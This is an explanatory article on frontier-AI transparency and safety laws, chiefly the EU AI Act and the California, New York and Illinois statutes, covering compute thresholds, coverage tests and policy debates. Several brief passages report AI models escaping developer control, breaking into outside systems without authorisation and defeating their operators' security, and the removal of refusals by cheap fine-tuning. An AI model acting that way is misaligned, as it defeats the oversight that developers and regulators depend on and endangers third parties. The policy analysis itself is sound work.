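# Transparency and safety obligations for developers of powerful AI models as an international principle

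## What are transparency and safety obligations for powerful AI models?

Transparency and safety obligations require the companies that train the most capable AI models to disclose certain facts about their models and about how they handle the models' dangers. The companies must also take steps to prevent severe harm, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with a model's help. The European Union, South Korea and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted laws of this kind since 2024. Many more governments have endorsed similar ideas in declarations, and the leading developers have made pledges that overlap with the laws.

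A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a frontier model of 2023 would not count as one now. California's statute, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a type of "foundation model", meaning a model with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing and adds duties for the most advanced of these, which it calls models "with systemic risk". Both laws identify the top tier mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The company that trains the model is its developer. EU law regulates the "provider", which places the model on the European market, wherever it is based.

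### Why duties attach to the model

ChatGPT is a product, or in legal terms an AI system, and GPT-5 is a model inside it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses this example to distinguish models from systems. The model processes text, images and audio, while the system combines several models with a chat window, filters, web access and other software. The EU AI Act also treats models as components of AI systems, not as systems in themselves.

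European lawmakers initially built the AI Act around systems and their uses. ChatGPT was released during the negotiations, and according to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lawmakers responded by adding a parallel set of rules for models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that these rules apply regardless of how a model is eventually used.

The first reason for this extra layer is that many products can depend on one model. If hospital software, a bank's chatbot and a programming tool all use the same model, a fault in it can affect all three. The firms that built those products did not train the model and often know little about how it was made. The European Commission's *Recital 101*, a passage from the Act's explanatory preamble, says model developers have a special responsibility because firms that use their models need to understand them,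 both to build products and to meet their own legal duties.

Some dangers also exist before a model is released. If a model can break into computer networks, anyone with a copy can use it to do so, including a thief, and the developer's own staff can do so months before release. California's law therefore covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models as well as from their release.

Model-level duties can miss harms that appear only in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment on language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Whether a CV-sorting tool treats applicants fairly also depends a good deal on how the employer sets it up, which the model's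 developer may never see. The EU therefore kept its product rules and added the model rules alongside them. In early 2025, the Commission had still not settled which precautions should apply to models and which to products.

Developers also have information that outsiders lack. Outsiders can see a model's answers, but the developer knows what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed on internal tests. Much of this never leaves the company. Leading companies also run internal models more capable than those they offer the public. Independent researchers cannot get this information by repeating the work, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for some secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and security, but note that it can also hide bad practice,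 such as training on unlicensed material.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is putting its law into practice, describes how the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold much of the expertise. Public bodies then check the companies' claims.

### Three meanings of transparency

The word "transparency" covers at least three things in this field, and the laws mostly demand two of them.

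Disclosure about a model covers how the developer trained it, what it can do, which tests it went through and where it fails. Developers usually disclose this in a model report, which many call a "model card" or "system card". In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must also draw up technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

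Disclosure about a company's safety practice covers which severe risks the company looks for, what test result would make it hold back a release, and who makes that decision. Most of this goes into the safety framework, a standing document that covers all of a developer's frontier models. The term "transparency report" is used in two ways. In California's law it means a report on a single model, whereas the transparency reports that companies submit under the G7's voluntary Hiroshima AI Process describe how the company as a whole manages risk.

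Disclosure does not provide the third kind of transparency, a technical understanding of a model's inner workings, even if a developer publishes every document it owns. A model spreads what it has learned across billions of numerical parameters, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Interpretability methods, which try to do this, still rest on large simplifying assumptions. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview notes that when nobody can find out why an AI system reached a decision about a job applicant, it is hard to tell whether the applicant was treated unfairly. The frontier-model laws largely omit this kind of transparency, probably because nobody yet knows how to comply with a general duty to explain.

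### What a safety duty requires

A safety duty requires a developer to assess risk, reduce it and keep managing it, but not to guarantee that no harm will occur. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* is a fair example, because everything it requires is work that a company can do and an inspector can check. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

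Current science leaves lawmakers little choice in what they can require of AI developers. Products in older safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability target. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance about what an AI model will never do. A law that required it would be practically a ban.

These obligations address large-scale harms. California's statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.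 The EU's "systemic risk" is broader and includes harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

The laws also differ in who sets the standard. California requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but lets the developer choose the thresholds. In the EU, the AI Act itself imposes the duty to mitigate risks. A company that follows the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary guide to compliance, must also justify to the regulator why a new model's risks are acceptable, according to a comparison of the laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

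An invented case shows how the documents fit together. A large developer, Tarnfield, is about to release a model. Its safety framework lists biological weapons as a risk and contains an if-then rule. If beginners using the model do at least twice as well on harmless stand-in laboratory tasks as beginners using a search engine, Tarnfield will not release it without added protection. In the trial, the search-engine group completes 12 percent of the tasks and the model group 30 percent, so the rule applies. Tarnfield builds a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests and repeats the trial, and the model group now completes 14 percent. Tarnfield then releases the model with a model report, in which it gives both results, describes the filter, and discloses that an outside team still got past it in 3 of 200 attempts.

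If Tarnfield had skipped the trial, it would have broken its own framework, and California could have fined it for that even if nobody was harmed. If it did everything right and someone still misused the model, it would have to report the incident if it was grave enough, but the harm alone would not prove that Tarnfield had broken its framework. Whether it was liable under ordinary law would be a separate question. In 2025, several real developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

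### Binding law and soft law

Binding law consists of rules that an authority or court can enforce. In the EU that authority is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, request access to a model for testing, require mitigation, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and request that it withdraw the model from the market (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A duty can exist before anyone can enforce it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only a year later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

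Soft law, which consists of declarations, principles, codes and pledges that state expectations but are not enforceable in themselves, keeps growing. On 4 December 2026, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers had signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" on responsible development. News followed two days later of an accord in which six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Bills differ from soft law because they would be binding if enacted, though they have no force until then. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious proposals on frontier AI in the US Congress.

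Voluntary and binding rules can overlap. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. In California, developers write their own safety frameworks, much as companies did under earlier pledges, but the law requires them to follow those frameworks. A US executive order of June 2026, by contrast, set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release.

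### Three senses of "common principle"

People who call these duties a common international principle may be making any of three claims, and the claims need very different evidence.

The weakest claim is that there is a repeated policy pattern, meaning that several governments have adopted similar measures, whether or not they agreed to do so. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts on frontier AI and finds four measures in all of them. Developers must adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. CSIS calls this an emerging global baseline, which is generous given the sample. Six of the nine texts are US state bills, and when CSIS wrote, one of these had been vetoed and two had not passed. The others are the EU's Code of Practice, a set of company pledges and a proposal by Anthropic. The three state laws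 are also not independent. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes them as sharing one core template, to which Illinois added, among other things, a yearly outside compliance audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify that audit as Illinois's main step beyond the other two laws.

"Common principle" can also mean a statement that governments endorse together. The best-known example is the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the first AI safety summit in November 2023. Such a statement is good evidence of what governments were willing to say jointly at the time, but it does not by itself oblige any developer to do anything.

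The strongest claim is that these duties form a rule of international law, which binds states. Such a rule usually comes from a treaty, which binds the states that join it, or from custom, which requires a general practice among states and their acceptance that the law requires that practice. The second condition for custom is hard to meet, because a government that regulates frontier models only because it thinks regulation is wise adds to the practice without showing that it felt legally bound. An international rule would normally bind developers only indirectly, by requiring each state to regulate the companies under its authority through national law.

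### Main instruments, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Instrument | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | No longer in force |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Soft law (governments) |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Soft law (companies) |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | Binding; model duties apply since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
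| December 2024 | Safety pledges by 17 Chinese companies | Soft law (companies) |
| February 2025 | G7 Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework | Soft law (voluntary company reports) |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act |
| September 2025 | China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Soft law (guidance) |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
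| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act (start date) | Binding |
| June 2026 | US executive order on pre-release access | Voluntary for companies |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Soft law (companies) |
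| December 2026 | White House accord on outside safety auditors | Voluntary agreement with six companies |
| December 2026 | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in the US Congress | Not enacted |

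## Why do governments choose these duties?

Governments often give four reasons for regulating the developers of frontier models. Developers know things that regulators do not. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company, and often outside the country. Competition rewards companies that cut safety work. A government that waits for full evidence of danger may act too late.

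*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes most of this case. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, when he vetoed a stricter safety bill. The group took more than 60 comments on a draft, published the final version in June 2025 and endorsed no particular legislation. California's current law, SB 53, followed three months later, and its drafters acknowledged in the text that they had drawn on the report.

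### The arguments for acting

The first argument for disclosure is that developers have information outsiders cannot see. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they publish. On average, they scored 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for how they reduce those risks, and 15 percent for the effects of their models in use. Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco and oil industries to show what can happen when outsiders lack such information. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company told the public that such projections were uncertain.

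Several people who commented on the draft objected that AI companies are more open than that. They have a point, since much of the report's evidence that models were becoming more dangerous comes from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose to publish. But even a company acting in good faith can stop publishing, and outsiders can't tell what it has left out.

Economists have long argued that companies have too little reason to prevent harm that falls on others. An attack planned with a model's help would mostly hurt people who had never used the model, so the developer would bear only part of the harm. National borders make this worse for places that host no frontier developer, because their governments have to manage the risks of models built by companies they can neither license nor tax. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo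 and colleagues, 2026) covers places in this position and counts the EU among them.

The risk of harm to others justifies some government action, but not necessarily requirements for disclosure and safety frameworks. Liability for damage would also make developers pay for harm to others, and so would compulsory insurance. Prevention is better for the gravest harms, because money paid afterwards does little for the victims of a mass-casualty attack. The argument for action is also strongest in the countries with the least influence over developers. California, by contrast, can directly regulate the 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies that are based there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Anton Leicht, a sceptic whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks countries without a frontier developer would do better to govern how models are deployed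 than to try to constrain how companies build them.

Competition gives developers a reason to cut safety testing, because a company that does less of it can release sooner. Bommasani and colleagues think disclosure can reverse this incentive. If every developer must publish its safety practices and someone independent checks them, a company that falls behind will be easy to spot, and the "race to the bottom" becomes a "race to the top". That depends on customers, insurers or courts penalizing companies that fall behind. The report bases this argument on reasoning about incentives and gives no measured case of an AI developer that improved because a rival had disclosed more.

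Companies sometimes hold back a model despite competition. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model could find security flaws in software. CSIS still treats this as an argument for legislation, since no authority could have compelled the decision and another company might have decided differently.

Governments also have to decide when to act. Bommasani and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. If a government acts early, with little evidence, its rules may be useless or unnecessary. If it waits, a sudden jump in model capabilities may leave no time to respond. Their main example of waiting too long is the internet. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines online. It spread out of his control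 and compromised 5 to 10 percent of those machines within a day. Researchers had known about the underlying weaknesses for years, but governments responded to single incidents and left the insecure design in place.

The choice of examples biases the argument somewhat, because the early warnings turned out to be right in all three of the report's main cases (the internet, tobacco and oil). Still, the proposed solution to the dilemma does not require the warnings to be right. Bommasani and colleagues recommend rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting. If the danger proves small, such rules will help to show that and will have imposed a fairly light burden.

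*Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 study that the Carnegie Endowment published and GovAI staff helped write, reports that risks that used to be hypothetical are now documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and got into external databases without authorisation. The dilemma is therefore much less acute for cyberattacks than it was in 2025, but it remains for dangers that nobody has yet observed, such as AI systems that take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves.

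### "Trust but verify"

The phrase "trust but verify" sums up California's law, in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. One reason to let companies design the practices is that any tests a regulator prescribed would soon be outdated. Public bodies check the claims because the companies have money at stake and do not fully understand their own products.

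Bommasani and colleagues propose several checks, each of which catches something the others would miss. Outside evaluators can find dangers that the developer overlooked, whistleblowers can reveal what it concealed, and incident reports capture harms that nobody foresaw. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a narrow list of reportable incidents and widen it as officials learn. They also note that many whistleblower protections cover only reports of lawbreaking. A developer that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might have broken no law, so an employee who reported it could have no protection.

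The 2026 study turns these principles into practical questions for the officials who administer SB 53. They must decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a safety framework has to be, and how to separate urgent incident reports from trivial ones. GovAI calls the law a first step and lists what California still needs, including more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents.

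The first of those gaps is large, because SB 53 as enacted relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) note that legislators removed a requirement for third-party audits before passage, so large developers need only disclose the role of outside evaluators. (Singer was a lead writer of both the 2025 report and the 2026 study.) California has since passed two laws on auditing (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). One creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and the other sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited.

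### How SB 1047 became SB 53

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. Comparing the two bills shows which duties survived political bargaining. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut a model down completely before they began training it. It would also have created new liability for harm and made cloud companies verify their customers' identities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists most of the provisions that SB 53 left out.

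| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required before training | Large developers must publish and follow one |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year | Added in July 2025, then removed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, including some contractors | Mainly staff who work on critical safety risks |
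| Customer checks by cloud companies | Required | Dropped |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the law could make people think the technology was under better control than it was. SB 53 hardly answers that objection. It too covers models above a high compute threshold, and most of its duties apply only to companies with revenue over $500 million. It differs from the vetoed bill far more in its duties, which are lighter. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

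Compulsory shutdown, often called a "kill switch", was among the most controversial parts of SB 1047. Critics thought it technically infeasible and a threat to open-source development. A developer that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download cannot switch off the copies. By mid-2026 lawmakers seemed to have dropped the idea, and CSIS did not find it in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

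In September, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety proposals. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that these revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. The agencies were to make recommendations on kill switches, compulsory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies and wider incident reporting. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. None of this binds developers yet, but it suggests that the defeat of a duty in 2024 may have been only temporary.

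### Why the laws resemble one another

One explanation is that Europe exported its rules. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU standards spread when companies find it easier to follow them everywhere and other governments then adopt something similar. CSIS doubts that this happened with frontier AI. The first influential document was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Most US state bills still use its compute threshold, and EU negotiators used it as a benchmark when they wrote their own chapter on frontier models. SB 1047 also went well beyond the AI Act by including compulsory shutdown, which even the European legislators who wanted the strictest law never considered.

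The CSIS study urges a US administration that dislikes European regulation not to regard the state laws as imports from Europe. Its conclusion is therefore convenient, but the dates support it.

Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether companies themselves apply EU rules outside Europe. Christoph (2026) contrasts the AI Act with the EU's data protection law. To comply with the data protection law, companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and they then gained nothing by keeping a weaker version for other countries. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which can stay the same everywhere, so a company can give European customers the full documentation and everyone else less. Iradukunda (2025) argues, however, that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Making a different model for each market would cost too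 much, so a company that signs the Code ends up following it worldwide.

The two are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where EU rules may eventually require changes to the model. Whether a developer can comply in one market alone also depends on the duty. It can write a summary of its training data for one market, but it cannot protect the model from theft only in Europe, since a thief who copies it in California has the same model that Europeans use. Measures against misuse fall in between. A filter that blocks dangerous requests could run for European users alone, whereas training the model to refuse those requests changes it for everyone, unless the company maintains two versions. A company can also stay out of the market. GovAI, introducing a June 2026 study on the subject, notes that companies have sometimes released models late in the EU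 and UK or not at all.

Even if Iradukunda's argument is right, it explains why a company would behave the same way in California as in Europe, but not why California's legislators wrote a similar law.

CSIS's own explanation is "coevolution", meaning that the same people and companies worked on all the texts at about the same time. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, publicly supported SB 1047 and, soon after its veto, began chairing a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and a lead writer of the California Report. State legislators coordinated their bills, many of the same campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied nearly everywhere. Few people from the Global South were involved.

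There have been more examples since. Gillian Hadfield, who had reviewed the draft of the California Report, is among the advisers Newsom chose for his 2026 order, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that report and helped write the 2026 study, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the study's advisers, has joined OpenAI.

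The influence of a small circle of experts can explain why the laws share concepts and vocabulary, but it is a weaker explanation of which duties became law. Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", yet the bill he supported failed, and the Code lets a company skip outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find suitable evaluators.

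The remaining explanation is that legislators mostly wrote down what leading companies were already doing. Many developers had published safety frameworks before any law required one, and the companies' Seoul pledges of May 2024 came before all three state laws. Anthropic also published a model transparency framework meant for legislators. CSIS finds that the bills that passed were the ones closest to industry practice, and cites Oxford research that found close agreement between company frameworks and the Code of Practice. The copying is almost literal in California, where each company writes the framework it must follow.

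This account explains the laws' shared duties better than the other two do, but the laws go further than the companies' pledges in some places and fall short of them in others. Incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers went beyond what companies had pledged at Seoul, and the California Report had recommended both. Companies had also promised at Seoul to hold back a model that is too dangerous. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have made this compulsory, but the final text omits it. CSIS attributes the removal of such provisions to industry opposition and a fear of being too prescriptive. Companies seem to have been willing to make the promise as long as they could decide when it applied.

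### Objections and replies

In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues warn that early choices about a technology are hard to undo. Critics who think these laws are premature can use the same argument, since a bad law is as hard to undo as an insecure network. Bommasani and colleagues would reply that a disclosure duty leaves companies free to change their methods. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a conservative think tank that is generally sceptical of regulation, accepts this reasoning and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The reply is weaker for the definitions that decide whom a law covers. An early draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update them, but under the final law a state department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them.

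Bommasani and colleagues respond to concerns about cost by arguing that companies already produce most of the required information for their own use. They also point to older rules that did not ruin the industries concerned. California's farms took in $59.4 billion in a year despite pesticide regulation, and seat belts did not make American cars unaffordable. But they concede that software is not tied to one country in the way that fields and cars are. If a foreign government makes a model more expensive to release, the developer may release it there later, as has sometimes happened in the EU and UK, although it is unclear how much of that delay comes from safety duties. Governments face costs too. The US federal scheme for reporting cyber incidents, which is much broader than anything planned for frontier AI, is expected to cost several billion dollars over ten years.

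Disclosure could also reassure people without protecting them, which some scholars call "transparency washing". The history of American cigarette labels supports this concern. From 1966, packs had to carry a single line about health, which tobacco companies had lobbied for in place of a stronger warning. Weak federal rules then overrode tougher efforts by the states. California's whistleblower protections may be a parallel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees qualify, so some may wrongly believe the law protects them.

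Bommasani and colleagues reply that published information lets journalists, researchers and campaigners hold companies to account, provided there are clear standards to judge it by. That is reasonable, but publishing information will not help much if the claims are wrong and nobody has the access needed to find out, which is why the missing audits matter so much to this objection.

In a study that otherwise welcomes the convergence, CSIS argues that governments have settled on whatever the industry would tolerate. It calls the shared measures a "minimum common denominator" and describes a "lock-in effect". After California passed a mild law, bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it, and New York dropped its requirement for outside evaluation.

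The effect has limits. In 2026 the Illinois legislature started from the same template but kept the compulsory audit that California and New York had dropped. California may now follow, but the push came from outside its disclosure system. The state cited as background to its September order a series of revelations about people apparently trying to make biological weapons with AI products, and about AI agents defeating the security measures of the companies that ran them.

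## Which developers and models are covered?

Coverage depends mostly on how much compute was used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and puts its heaviest duties on the provider. California, New York and Illinois set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. South Korea's enforcement decree also uses 10^26 for its safety duties, but they apply to AI systems rather than models.

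### The EU's two levels

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb that is easier to check. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

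The Commission treats this rule as indicative only, because it can wrongly include some models and exclude others. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP may produce text, but it isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A smaller model is general-purpose if it can handle many kinds of task.

A model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long before they train, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, which means a notice can be due before the model exists.

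The provider can contest the presumption, but it must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results showing that its model performs worse than the leading ones. It cannot argue that its safeguards have dealt with the danger, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise. A new model that only equals the leading models of 2024 might therefore fall outside the upper tier in 2027, even though it could help someone build a weapon just as well as those models could.

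The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as top-tier if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold without a new law.

### The $500 million test

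The three state laws share most of their definitions. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two tests.

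Several of SB 53's duties apply to developers below the revenue line, although CSIS describes the law as covering only those above it. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. A smaller developer's report needs only the release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts, not a risk assessment. All three states also require smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and forbid them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. Only large developers need a safety framework or, in Illinois, a yearly audit.

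The states can do little to enforce the lighter duties. In all three laws, the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large frontier developers, so an attorney general could not use them to fine a smaller company that published no report. In California, an employee could at least sue over retaliation.

Revenue is easy to audit but a poor guide to danger. A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors, spend it on training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and have no sales. It would not need a safety framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. The rule on affiliates does cover a small laboratory that belongs to a big company. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the start-up too, because it applied based on the cost of the computing used for the model ($100 million or more), regardless of the developer's revenue.

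New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. California's law has neither limit.

### Estimating a model's compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its compute with a standard formula:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but it is usually accurate enough to determine whether a model is above or below a threshold.

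For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the parameter counts reported in the news can be misleading. For these "sparse" models, N is the number of parameters used per token. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its compute would fall to 6 × 10^24, a twentieth of the figure above.

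| Model | Compute | EU | States, developer's revenue $200 million | States, developer's revenue $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Lighter duties only | All duties |
| The same, but with 50 billion parameters in use per token | 6 × 10^24 | Basic duties, unless designated | Not covered | Not covered |

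### Later training and modified models

The formula covers the main training run, but the laws count later training too. The state laws add the operations used in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for good answers) and other material modifications. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model, although neither stage reaches 10^26 alone. The EU total is also cumulative. The Commission treats anything a provider does to a model after the main run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects the provider to keep tracking the total.

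Under EU rules, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission tied the threshold to the original compute because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a bigger model.

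The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third compute threshold. The threshold is poorly suited to dangerous modifications, because someone with a copy of a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing harmful requests with a tiny fraction of that compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly alters the systemic risk, but a modifier who relied on the figure could reasonably object.

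California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute the company itself has used or intends to use. A firm that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside both laws. Illinois's shorter definition probably has the same effect.

### Open-weight and internal models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The state laws do not exempt such models. The EU partly exempts those below the systemic-risk tier. Their providers need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and providers from outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because the parameters reveal little about the data used.

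Many models that companies market as open would not qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A licence that bans commercial use, or requires a special licence above a certain number of users, does not qualify. The provider also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. The exemption does not apply to models above the systemic-risk line.

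The EU and the states differ more over models that a company does not release. The state laws apply once a developer begins training a model with enough compute. A large developer's safety framework must cover dangers from internal use, including the danger that a model gets around the company's oversight. The only obligation that starts later is the transparency report, which is due when the developer makes the model available to others. Giving the model to outside testers does not count as making it available.

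Under the EU's AI Act, the duties depend on whether the provider places the model on the European market. The Commission counts some internal use as placement, such as when a company runs its own model in a process essential to a service it sells, or when the use affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that a Californian laboratory uses only to speed up its own research probably falls outside the Act, even if it is the most capable model in existence, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. If the company later releases the model in Europe, the duty to assess risks covers the model's whole life, but by then the period of internal use is over.

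A developer can also avoid the EU rules by clearly excluding the European market from the permitted uses of its model. If another firm then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that firm becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

### Which harms count

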